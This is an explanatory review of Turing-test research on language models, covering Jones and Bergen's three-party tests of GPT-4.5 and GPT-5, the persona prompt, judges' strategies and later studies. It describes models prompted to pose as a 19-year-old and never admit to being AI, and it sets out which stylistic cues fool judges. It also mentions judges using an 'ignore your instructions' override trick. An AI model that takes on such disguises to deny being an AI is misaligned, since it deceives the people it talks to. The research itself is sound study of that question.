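# Do language models that pass for human only write like people, or also behave like them?

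## What human-likeness tests measure and what they can miss

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and must decide whether a partner is a person or a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950, when no computer could hold a conversation. For most of the time since then, machines failed such tests, but some large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have now passed. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports passes for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

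A pass leaves unclear whether a model behaves like people or only types like them. People have recognisable ways of typing, such as short messages, dropped capitals and slang, which a model can copy. They also turn down bad offers, prefer one product to another, and settle on shared words for things with whoever they are talking to. A model that copies the typing could be judged "human" whether or not it does these other things as people do. These tests have no bearing on whether a machine is conscious.

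### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who types questions to both and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

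In Turing's imitation game, the questions could be about anything. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem, and the sum 34957 plus 70764, which the respondent answers after thirty seconds with 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Later in the paper, he explained that a machine programmed for the game would imitate human weakness at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

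Turing's standard for success was whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with a machine in the game as with a man and a woman. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) run both games and use the man's success at passing for a woman as the benchmark for the machine. Most other experimenters have used a fixed pass mark. Some chose 70% because Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes, though he did not offer that figure as a pass mark. The usual mark now is 50%, which is chance. Jones and Bergen compute a win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%.

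The rules of a test affect its outcome. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and in 37 games only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, for the person. We can't infer much about current systems from a model this old, but the result is a reason to check the time limit whenever a model is reported to have passed.

Turing also described a version of the game with a single partner, leaving out the woman. In the 1950 paper he compared it to an oral examination. In a BBC radio discussion of January 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. The jurors were not to be experts on machines, which makes the machine's task easier. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) explains this condition as a challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority to let an ordinary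 person try to pick out the machine.

Studies use different names for the roles. Here, the judge is the person who asks the questions and decides, and a witness is a person or machine being questioned. In the two-party test, the judge talks to one witness. In the three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for a machine because the judge can compare it with an actual person instead of a remembered idea of one, and because the judge knows that exactly one witness is a machine. In a two-party test, a judge can call every witness human.

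In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model instructed to write like a person, in two formats. It looked undetectable in one and fairly easy to detect in the other. In two-minute chats with one partner, judges correctly identified the model 18 times out of 41 (44%). In five-minute chats with the model and a person side by side, they were right 22 times out of 31 (71%). The samples are small, and the improvement can't be attributed to the second partner alone, because the longer test also offered a bonus for correct verdicts and used a quiz to screen out inattentive participants.

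### ELIZA and the judge's expectations

Every human-likeness test relies on somebody's idea of how people and machines behave. The standard example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explains that the program scans the user's sentence for keywords and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers a stock reply about fathers, such as a question about what else comes to mind. The program also swaps pronouns, which turns "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It stores sentences containing "my" and returns to them when the user's latest remark has no keyword. If all of this fails, it uses an all-purpose line from a list.

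ELIZA did nothing more than this, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Researchers call this tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities the ELIZA effect. Block worried that if two hundred lines of code can have this effect, a longer program with no more intelligence might fool almost anyone.

ELIZA is still useful as a check on whether judges are paying attention. In the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, judges picked ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time. Gullibility may explain some of those verdicts, but many judges said the program did not match what they expected of an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human and how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. Both ideas can change within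 a few years as people get used to chatbots.

### How a language model produces text

A language model computes a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that could follow the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lowering a setting called temperature makes it choose the most likely words more often. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word across a vast quantity of Internet text, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Many models then go through a second, much shorter phase called instruction tuning, which adjusts them towards the responses that people prefer (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Embers of Autoregression*). The result is an assistant that follows requests and has an assistant's manner by default. A persona prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the conversation, that gives the model a character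 to play and a way of writing. It changes which continuations are likely without changing the network. The prompt that Jones and Bergen used describes an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This description mostly covers how such a person would write, and much less what they would decide.

### Four things a model can match

Suppose one player has ten dollars to divide and offers a second player two dollars. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A model acting as the second player can resemble people in four ways.

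- Style is how the reply is worded: "nah lol" or "I must respectfully decline", with or without typos.
- Content is what the reply says. A person might complain that the split is unfair, while a model in the same spot might remark that two dollars is better than nothing.
- The choice is whether the player takes the money.
- The spread of choices is how a whole group of people divides. If sixty people in a hundred refuse and forty accept, a model that refuses every time makes a perfectly human choice on each occasion and is still unlike the group.

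A model can have any of these without the others. Style is separate from the rest, since rewording a refusal doesn't turn it into an acceptance. "Behavioural correspondence" means agreement in content, choices and spread. The model says, chooses and does the same things as people in the same situation, and its responses vary as much as theirs do.

Turing made a version of the last point about a differential analyser, a calculating machine whose answers vary slightly because it works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but when asked for pi, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others suitably smaller ones. An interrogator would then find the two machines very hard to tell apart. To imitate the analyser well, the computer has to match how its answers vary, and no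 single answer could show whether it had.

### Why behaviour leaves the mechanism open

A model that matched people in all four respects might still work nothing like a person. Block argued this with an imaginary machine. The number of conversations a typist could get through in an hour is unimaginably large but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. They load these conversations into a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It would continue this way for the full hour whatever the interrogator typed. Block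 concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them down.

Nobody could build this machine, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle. If it is, being able to reply sensibly does not guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Block argues that a machine with its own general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child does, so he rejects the objection that his argument would credit every program's intelligence to its programmers. He also grants that Martians who behaved like us through quite different inner processes would be intelligent. So the argument does not show that language models are unintelligent, and they are not lookup tables of the kind he imagined.

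A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the diagnosis and locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. The two sides disagree about what intelligence is, but they can agree that readers cannot tell from a transcript, however human it looks, what process wrote it. This narrower point is the one that matters for the experiments on language models.

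### What a judge's accuracy can show

One piece of mathematics connects a judge's success rate with the size of the difference between people and a machine. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives it for AI-written text, though the result is a standard one in statistics. Assume that human and machine texts are equally common and that the judge sees them one at a time. Each source has a distribution, which assigns a probability to every text the source might produce. The total variation distance between the two distributions, D, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) defines it. An event here is any yes-or-no property of a text, such as containing a typo or refusing an offer. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both sources. The best accuracy that any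 judge can reach is

(1 + D) / 2

An ideal judge knows both distributions and assigns each text to the source more likely to produce it. This judge errs only when the other source wrote the text, which happens with probability (1 − D)/2.

Suppose people refuse the two-dollar offer 60% of the time and a machine refuses it 10% of the time, and that both word their replies in exactly the same style. The probabilities of refusal differ by 0.5, so D is 0.5 and the best possible accuracy is 75%. A judge can reach it by calling every refusal human and every acceptance machine. Out of 100 people and 100 runs of the machine, this rule gets 60 people and 90 runs right, or 150 out of 200. A second judge who looks only at the spelling of the same replies is right 50% of the time, because the spelling doesn't differ. An experimenter who used only the second judge would report that the machine is indistinguishable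 from people, even though it accepts the offer more than twice as often as they do.

A judge's accuracy therefore sets only a lower limit on the difference, D. If a judge is right 75% of the time, D is at least 0.5. If a judge is right half the time, D could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, a judge who looks only at spelling would still be right only half the time even if people always refused the offer and the machine always accepted it. The same holds for trained classifiers, which studies of social-media replies use as judges.

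Seeing both witnesses at once does not help a judge who attends to the wrong thing, and in this example it does not help one who attends to choices either. In 54% of pairs the person refuses and the machine accepts, in 4% the reverse happens, and in the remaining 42% both make the same choice, so the judge has to guess. The judge is right in the first 54% and in about half of the 42%, which again gives 75% accuracy. Where witnesses can differ in more than one yes-or-no choice, a side-by-side comparison can be more accurate than judging one witness at a time.

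When judges' accuracy is well below 50%, it is unclear whether the machine has passed. Judges who reliably pick the machine as the human still distinguish the two, because reversing their verdicts would reliably identify the machine. Rahimov and colleagues go further, arguing that a machine should never beat people at this test and that such a result points to a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen treat it as a stronger kind of success, because some people also come across as more human than others. Their explanation is plausible, since judges can share a wrong idea of what people are like, but a machine that wins this way has matched that idea rather than actual people.

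The spread of choices is especially easy for human judges to miss. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, give a simple case. Suppose people choose evenly among several acceptable sentences, while a model always produces the same one. A judge who doesn't know about the repetition can only guess, because that sentence looks entirely human. With ten sentences in the set, D is 0.9, and a judge who did know would be right 95% of the time.

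The researchers found the same thing in real systems, though small ones by present standards. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each news headline was, and a classifier then tried to separate human headlines from those written by a model. With the ratings alone, the classifier's error rate implies an accuracy of about 71%. When the researchers lowered the temperature so that the model kept to its most likely words, accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance, so the model had improved a great deal by the human ratings. They also gave the classifier the probability that the model assigned to each headline, which reveals whether the model keeps to a narrow range. With both the ratings and the probabilities, accuracy rose from about 74% to 87% as the temperature came down. Lowering the temperature had made individual headlines more convincing but the collection less like a collection of human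 headlines. The test used only 100 sentences from each source, but the gap is wide, and a system for replying to Reddit comments showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

### Which situations a test samples

D also depends on what the judge asks. Schnell points out that someone inspecting a finished essay has no control over the evidence, while Turing's interrogator can choose each question based on the last answer. Good questions make the person and the machine respond differently, which raises both D and the highest accuracy the judge can reach. If the judge talks about the weather and never makes the two-dollar offer, D could be close to zero even for a machine that would behave very differently from people once money was involved.

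McCoy and colleagues argue that this is usual. People and language models share some properties and differ in others, and a test designed with humans in mind, or with no particular machine in mind, will tend to measure the shared ones. They propose starting from what developers trained the model to do, which is to predict the next word of Internet text, and working out where that should make it fail. They predict, for example, that a model will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

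McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers, in which the writer shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did well with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the Internet, and badly with a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer there but no harder in principle. When asked to put a reversed sequence of words back in order, it was correct 97% of the time for probable sentences and 53% for improbable ones. Test sentences taken from ordinary text would rarely reveal these failures, because improbable sentences are by definition rare there. McCoy and colleagues suggest using such questions in a Turing test, which they would rename the "limitation game".

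These scores come from a 2023 model, and current models may not fail on the same items. Telling GPT-4 to work step by step already raised its decoding accuracy, though it still decoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the items, and they suspect that people show most of the same tendencies to a lesser degree. To establish that a model behaves differently from people, and by how much, an experimenter has to put both in the same situation and compare what they do.

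## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the three-party Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several Turing tests comparing language models with people at the University of California San Diego since 2023. They published their three-party results in May 2026. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of five-minute games when the model had a persona prompt, and in 36% without one. The model was the same in both cases, so any explanation of why it passed has to include what the prompt changed.

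### Earlier tests

The online game "Human or Not?" drew over 1.5 million players, according to *Who are you?* (2026). Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it was. Players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when their partner was a bot. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) objected that two minutes leaves little time for hard questions and that players had to show they were human while judging their partner. The game also had no weak program as a baseline, so inattention could explain some of the errors.

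Jones and Bergen first ran a two-party test that was open to anyone online, with games of up to five minutes and ELIZA as the weak program. GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Across 4,730 games, judges called it human in 6% of games with its worst prompt and 49.7% with its best, against 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a more controlled version, in which 500 paid participants each played a single game. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. In the first test, a year earlier, no prompt had got GPT-3.5 past 20%. The prompt, the model version and the judges had all changed since then, and the earlier judges were volunteers who could play repeatedly and improved with practice.

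GPT-4 passed the 2024 test by the usual 50% mark, but the judges could still tell it from people to some extent. They called people human 67% of the time and GPT-4 human 54% of the time, so with equal numbers of each, they would have been right 56.5% of the time. A machine that scores 50% in a two-party test was called human half the time, which is a weaker result than being impossible to tell from a person. The three-party test addresses this by making the judge choose between the machine and a person.

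Before 2025, machines did badly in three-party Turing tests. In two earlier tests, including the one without a time limit by Temtsin and colleagues, judges identified older models more than 90% of the time. In January 2025, Temtsin and colleagues wrote that repeating their test might not be worthwhile until several more versions of GPT had come out. Jones and Bergen posted their first three-party results two months later.

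### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played up to eight rounds, half of them as the judge and half as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app, wrote first in each, and had up to five minutes to decide. Judges also said how confident they were and why. They learned whether they had been right only at the end of the experiment and earned nothing extra for correct verdicts.

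The researchers delayed the machine's messages because instant replies would reveal that a machine was writing. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, 0.03 seconds for each character of the previous message, and a short random pause for thinking. A 20-character reply to a 40-character question would take a little over eight seconds.

The two main models were GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta. Each played with and without the persona prompt. ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without the persona prompt, served as weak opponents. The 1,023 games gave these win rates:

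| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, both models passed in both groups, and GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in each. Without the prompt, both models failed with the students. With the online workers, neither model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both formally passed. This is weak evidence because each model played only 70 to 76 of these games, which leaves a margin of error of about 11 or 12 percentage points either way, and the criterion is easier to meet with fewer games. ELIZA lost clearly in both groups on similar numbers of games,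 so the test could at least detect large differences. Jones and Bergen conclude that the models do not robustly pass without the persona prompt.

GPT-4o never played with the persona prompt in these games, so its 21% doesn't show how far behind GPT-4.5 it was. Without the prompt, neither model did significantly better than a program from the 1960s. In a two-party test, judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona.

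The median conversation was eight messages long, with about half from the witness, and the persona prompt included an instruction to keep most replies under five words. A typical verdict on GPT-4.5 may therefore have rested on about twenty words of its writing. When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, more confident judges tended to be wrong more often. Judges' age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict their accuracy across the two groups.

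### Fifteen minutes

To test whether the judges had run out of time, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with a limit of 15 minutes and no option to finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, the nearest replacement, with the same persona prompt. In 396 games with 205 online workers, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed, but GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance once the researchers corrected for having tested two models, so it is much weaker evidence than GPT-4.5's 73% that a model can beat people.

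The conversations were nearly three times as long as before, with a median of 22 messages. The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically significant by itself, and the two studies recruited different people. But both rates fell, and judges in the five-minute study had also done better against LLaMa in longer games. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% doesn't show whether the extra time helped, because the model changed along with the time limit.

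GPT-5 played only with the persona prompt, so the replication did not test how it would do without one. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test might be more demanding if it lasted an hour or more, or if it used expert judges, rewards for accuracy, or practice with feedback. Other researchers have run the test in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) and in spoken conversation (*Human or Machine?*, 2026).

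### What the persona prompt asks for

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the study, includes the full prompt, which has one part headed "Personality" and another headed "Linguistic Style".

Under the style instructions, the model should never end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe to mark missing letters. Most replies should have fewer than five words. The model can use slang such as "fr" and "ngl", but not in every other word.

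The instructions about character describe a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, is a bit nerdy and introverted, is always very chill, and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. The character doesn't know much about the world and doesn't pretend to. A few instructions under "Linguistic Style" also concern conduct more than wording. The model should sometimes ask questions back, occasionally be dry and a bit humorous, and speak only American English. The model has to fill in for itself what this 19-year-old believes, wants or would choose.

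The prompt without a persona began with two sentences telling the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts then gave the same background: the rules, recent news, the top of the music chart, the participants' pay or course timetable, and the current time. They also told the model to keep most messages under 30 characters, avoid special formatting, guess if asked about the weather, and never admit to being an AI. The gap between 36% and 73% is therefore between two prompts that both instructed the model to hide that it was an AI. Both also told it to be brief, though the persona prompt added a stricter instruction. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reports that the students' version of the persona text differed from the other group's only in the name of the recruitment system.

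Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and kept the persona prompt because it did best. They argue that the prompt's importance doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some instruction, and developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This fairly answers the complaint that whoever wrote the prompt deserves the credit, but it leaves open which of the prompt's instructions were responsible for the pass.

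The three-party study can't settle that, because it only compared results with and without the whole persona prompt. Two older experiments each changed either writing style or behavior alone. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen took three prompts and varied only how many spelling and grammar errors the model should make. For each prompt, GPT-4 had a higher success rate with more errors: 24% with a few errors and 20% with none for the first, 50% with some and 35% with few for the second, and 39% with many and 12% with some for the third. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the 12% comes from only 16 games. The website also sent more games to prompts that were already doing well, which makes the low figures unreliable. Still, the experiment tested style directly, and two of the three comparisons show a sizeable effect.

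León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, tested three versions of GPT-4o that were meant to differ in agreeableness, the personality trait of being kind, trusting and cooperative. They adapted one of the 2023 prompts by translating it into Spanish and adding Mexican slang and local news. Each of 102 students in Monterrey chatted with all three versions for five minutes. The students judged the disagreeable version human 52% of the time, the neutral one 57% and the agreeable one 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had to name the most human of the three, 49 chose the agreeable version, 30 the disagreeable one and 23 the neutral one, and the agreeable version's lead was significant. Personality does seem to matter when judges compare witnesses directly, but the neutral version came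 last, so more agreeable versions didn't always seem more human. No real person was among the witnesses, so the experiment can't show whether any of the versions was closer to how people behave.

Neither experiment varied both style and character. That would take four versions of the prompt in one three-party test: one with both, one with only style, one with only character, and one with neither. Jones and Bergen call for more rigorous work on which features of a prompt matter. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, Bergen suggests why the models failed without a persona. They can appear human, but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". On this account, they could play the 19-year-old on request, but would not come up with that approach when told only to seem human.

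### What judges asked and why they decided as they did

Jones and Bergen had GPT-4o sort the judges' questions and reasons into categories. In earlier studies, its labels had matched those of human raters about as well as the raters' labels matched one another. A game could fall into several categories. In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk, asking about the witness's day, job or home. In 50%, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked outright whether the witness was human. In 13%, they tested the witness's awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface, and in 12% they tested knowledge or reasoning.

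So most judges did not try the kind of question Turing had in mind, and few can have tested how a witness makes decisions. The closest category in the coding scheme, invented scenarios and games, makes up only part of the 12%. Small talk is also easy for a language model. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, which Jones and Bergen attribute to the large amount of writing about such experiences in the models' training data.

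Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a known trick for getting a chatbot to abandon its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Students were more accurate than the online workers with almost every strategy, so the fact that they asked more logic and maths questions doesn't explain their advantage. Jones and Bergen suspect that shared knowledge helped them, since a student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to eat on campus.

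Judges most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict (27% of cases). One wrote "they had a typo". The second most common reason was the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many judges had only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be most accurate when the judge mentioned how a witness handled questions, or a witness's ignorance of something "that any AI should know".

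Style was also the most common reason people gave for their verdicts in the earlier tests, at 35% in 2023 and 43% in 2024. These figures don't show a trend, because the categories changed between studies. The reasons people gave may also differ from what influenced them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the self-reports in the 2023 test suggest style played a dominant role but don't establish that it caused the verdicts.

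### Whether tricks of style can explain the wins

Jones and Bergen take up the objection that the models won by cheap tricks, such as grammar and vocabulary that nobody associates with an AI. They accept that the judges' attention to style gives it some support. Their answer is that every game compares the model with an actual person. To win, it has to seem more human than half of the people it faces, so that models "might fail for superficial reasons" but can't succeed by tricks alone. (The preprint had a stronger wording, that a model must appear more human than each person it meets. A win rate of 73% doesn't require that.)

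The argument works against the simplest version of the objection, that a model can pass on writing style alone. A program that can't follow a conversation is unlikely to pass by dropping its full stops when a real person is answering the same judge. GPT-4.5 had to give believable answers to whatever judges asked.

Being human helps a witness only if it shows in the chat and the judge notices. Suppose a judge asks both witnesses about their weekend and their answers are equally believable, so the content doesn't help the judge choose. If the machine writes in clipped slang and seven in ten judges take it for the human because of that, it wins 70% of such games. The machine had to match the person on content, but its whole lead came from its writing style. As Jones and Bergen say, tricks alone would not have been enough, but without them the machine would have won only about half the games.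 Comparing the machine with real people does not rule out this explanation.

Some evidence suggests that writing style helps machines pass as human. In the 2023 test, judges who decided that a machine was human often mentioned its informal tone, slang and abbreviations. When they correctly decided that a real person was human, they rarely mentioned these and were more likely to cite a plausible life story. The machines displayed this informal style, which judges associate with people, more than people did. In 2024, however, the most common reasons for calling a witness an AI included being too informal and seeming to force a persona, and judges gave these reasons for real people as well as for GPT-4. It is therefore still unknown how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from style. The persona prompt roughly doubled its win rate without changing its knowledge or abilities, but the prompt changed the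 character it played as well as how it typed.

A win rate of 73% also means that judges could tell GPT-4.5 from the average participant. If both witnesses were people drawn at random from the same group, the average win rate would be 50%. GPT-4.5's messages differed in some way from what the average person wrote, and the judges took the difference as a sign that the writer was human. Readers of transcripts had made the same mistake about an older model in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024).

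If Jones and Bergen are right that people also vary in how human they seem, GPT-4.5 may resemble one of the more convincing people. Each participant was the human witness in about four games, too few to check this person by person. Someone whose true win rate is 50% will win all four about one time in sixteen, so a perfect record doesn't show that a person is unusually convincing.

Even if they are right, this supports a narrower claim than "indistinguishable from people". The human witnesses were 284 different people, with an average age of 21 among the students and 39 among the online workers. GPT-4.5 played the same character in all 254 of its games with the prompt, changing the name and sometimes the city. One such witness might pass for an unusually convincing person, but a group of them would look nothing like a group of people. The repeated sentence has the same problem, since it looks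 human until a judge sees how often it comes up. Judges had a slight chance to notice the repeated character because each was due to meet the persona twice, once from GPT-4.5 and once from LLaMa, but they were not significantly more accurate the second time.

Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been asked to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, which an experiment could test. If people with those instructions also beat people without them 73% of the time, GPT-4.5's advantage would come from the character rather than the model.

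Judges may fail because human and model text are alike, or because they look for the wrong clues. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations for written answers. They asked people and models to explain what was happening in short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, kept only the correct explanations, and showed more than 3,800 people one human and one model answer each. A simple statistical model given only features such as length, typos, punctuation and tone picked out the human answer 98.3% of the time against GPT-4 and 92.5% against GPT-5. Human judges did far worse, and worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. They still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's. The remaining clues to GPT-5 were its heavier punctuation and fewer typos.

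The accuracy figures come from single answers by models that weren't told to write like a person, so they don't carry over to GPT-4.5's chats. They do make it likely that judges often fail more because their picture of AI is out of date than because of the text itself. The persona prompt removes the clues that remained in GPT-5's answers, at least those in full stops and apostrophes.

### Training a model on the judges' transcripts

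*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) used the three-party transcripts to identify the traits that made human witnesses recognisable, then trained models to show more of them. Of the 1,116 games in the released data, it excluded those in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557. The original judges had correctly identified the human in 55% of these.

The researchers gave each pair of conversations to GPT-5 and asked it to say which witness was human and why. It was right 65% of the time and produced 2,735 reasons, which they grouped and condensed into 32 statements such as "Uses lowercase texting style." GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement, and a simple classifier learned how much weight each rating should have. They kept the 16 statements with the largest weights. A conversation's score is

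a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₆w₁₆ + b

where each a is a rating, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the witness was human. The largest weight by far, 1.37, belongs to keeping replies brief and casual. One extra point on that rating multiplies the odds of "human" by about four, if the other ratings stay the same. Small typos and uneven punctuation have a weight of 0.71, so a point there doubles the odds, and lower-case typing has 0.47.

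Several weights are negative, including those for natural idiomatic phrasing (−0.73), niche cultural references (−0.50) and casual slang (−0.22). All else equal, the classifier rates a witness who uses more slang as more likely to be a machine. This could be because models told to use slang used more of it than people did, but a classifier can also give a trait a negative weight because it overlaps with another trait.

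Using only the 16 ratings, a classifier labeled 77% of single conversations correctly, which puts the distance D between the human and machine conversations at 0.54 or more. The original judges, who could compare two witnesses directly, did little better than chance on the same games. But the machine conversations include ELIZA's and those of the models without a persona, so the 77% doesn't show how well the classifier would do against GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt.

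Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 medical patients and had eight language models write conversations for them, seven per patient. They scored these conversations and formed pairs in which one had a clearly higher score than the other. They then trained seven openly available models, with one billion to 72 billion parameters, to make conversations like the higher-scoring ones more likely and conversations like the lower-scoring ones less likely. Language models wrote all of the examples, so the trained models had no human conversations to copy.

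The scores rose for models of every size. The researchers closely examined Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its biggest change was in brief, casual replies. Its conversations also became more alike in their brevity, their use of follow-up questions and how directly the patient answered questions about themselves, while their use of slang became more varied. The models showed no consistent loss on two tests of emotional understanding.

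Then 69 people played doctors, chatted with two simulated patients side by side, and said which seemed more human, producing 326 usable comparisons. The trained Qwen model had a win rate of 62%, the untrained one 54%, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 34%. The trained model's eight-point lead over the untrained one could shrink a good deal in a repeat, since each was in only a little over 200 comparisons. Of the 55 people who explained how they had decided, 22 mentioned brevity. The comparison did not include the untrained model with an instruction to keep its replies short, which would have been a sensible control.

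Hasan and colleagues' study also didn't compare the trained model with a person. The 62% means that the model seemed more human than other chatbots, so it can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 73% against real people. The study lists patient simulation among the uses for more human-like models. For that use, it matters whether a simulated patient hides a symptom or refuses a treatment about as often as real patients do, but the study measured only how human the patients seemed.

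## Turing tests with machine judges, other languages and speech

Jones and Bergen's judges were students and online workers in the United States who mostly made small talk in written English. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate depends on those judges and that setting as well as on the model. Other researchers have replaced the human judge with software, run the test in Finnish, or had people listen to a voice instead of reading text.

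### People and classifiers judging the same answers

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests on these answers with 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges. The study came out in October 2026, but its first preprint dates from 2022, and most of its AI systems are now old.

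Three of the tasks involved language: writing a caption for a photo, answering a cue word with another word, and chatting. The other three involved vision: naming a photo's main colour, naming three things in it, and looking at it while an eye tracker recorded the gaze. For the eye-tracking task, the AI systems predicted where a person would look. A judge saw one answer, or read one finished conversation, and said whether it came from a person or a machine, with half coming from each. The judges couldn't ask questions, which is one reason to call the tests "Turing-like", as the researchers do.

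The main machine judges were simple classifiers. For captions, a language model first turned each caption into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its meaning. A program then looked for the rule that best separated known human captions from known machine captions, and the researchers tested this rule on captions that the program had not seen. It never saw the photos. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), the preprint of the study, gives the share of answers that each kind of judge labelled correctly:

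| Task | People, on human answers | People, on machine answers | Classifier, on human answers | Classifier, on machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

The classifiers also did much better than people on word associations, where people correctly labelled 58% of human words and 47% of machine words. People did better only on colours, with 55% and 61%. In the published version, the classifiers still did better in most tasks, according to *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report.

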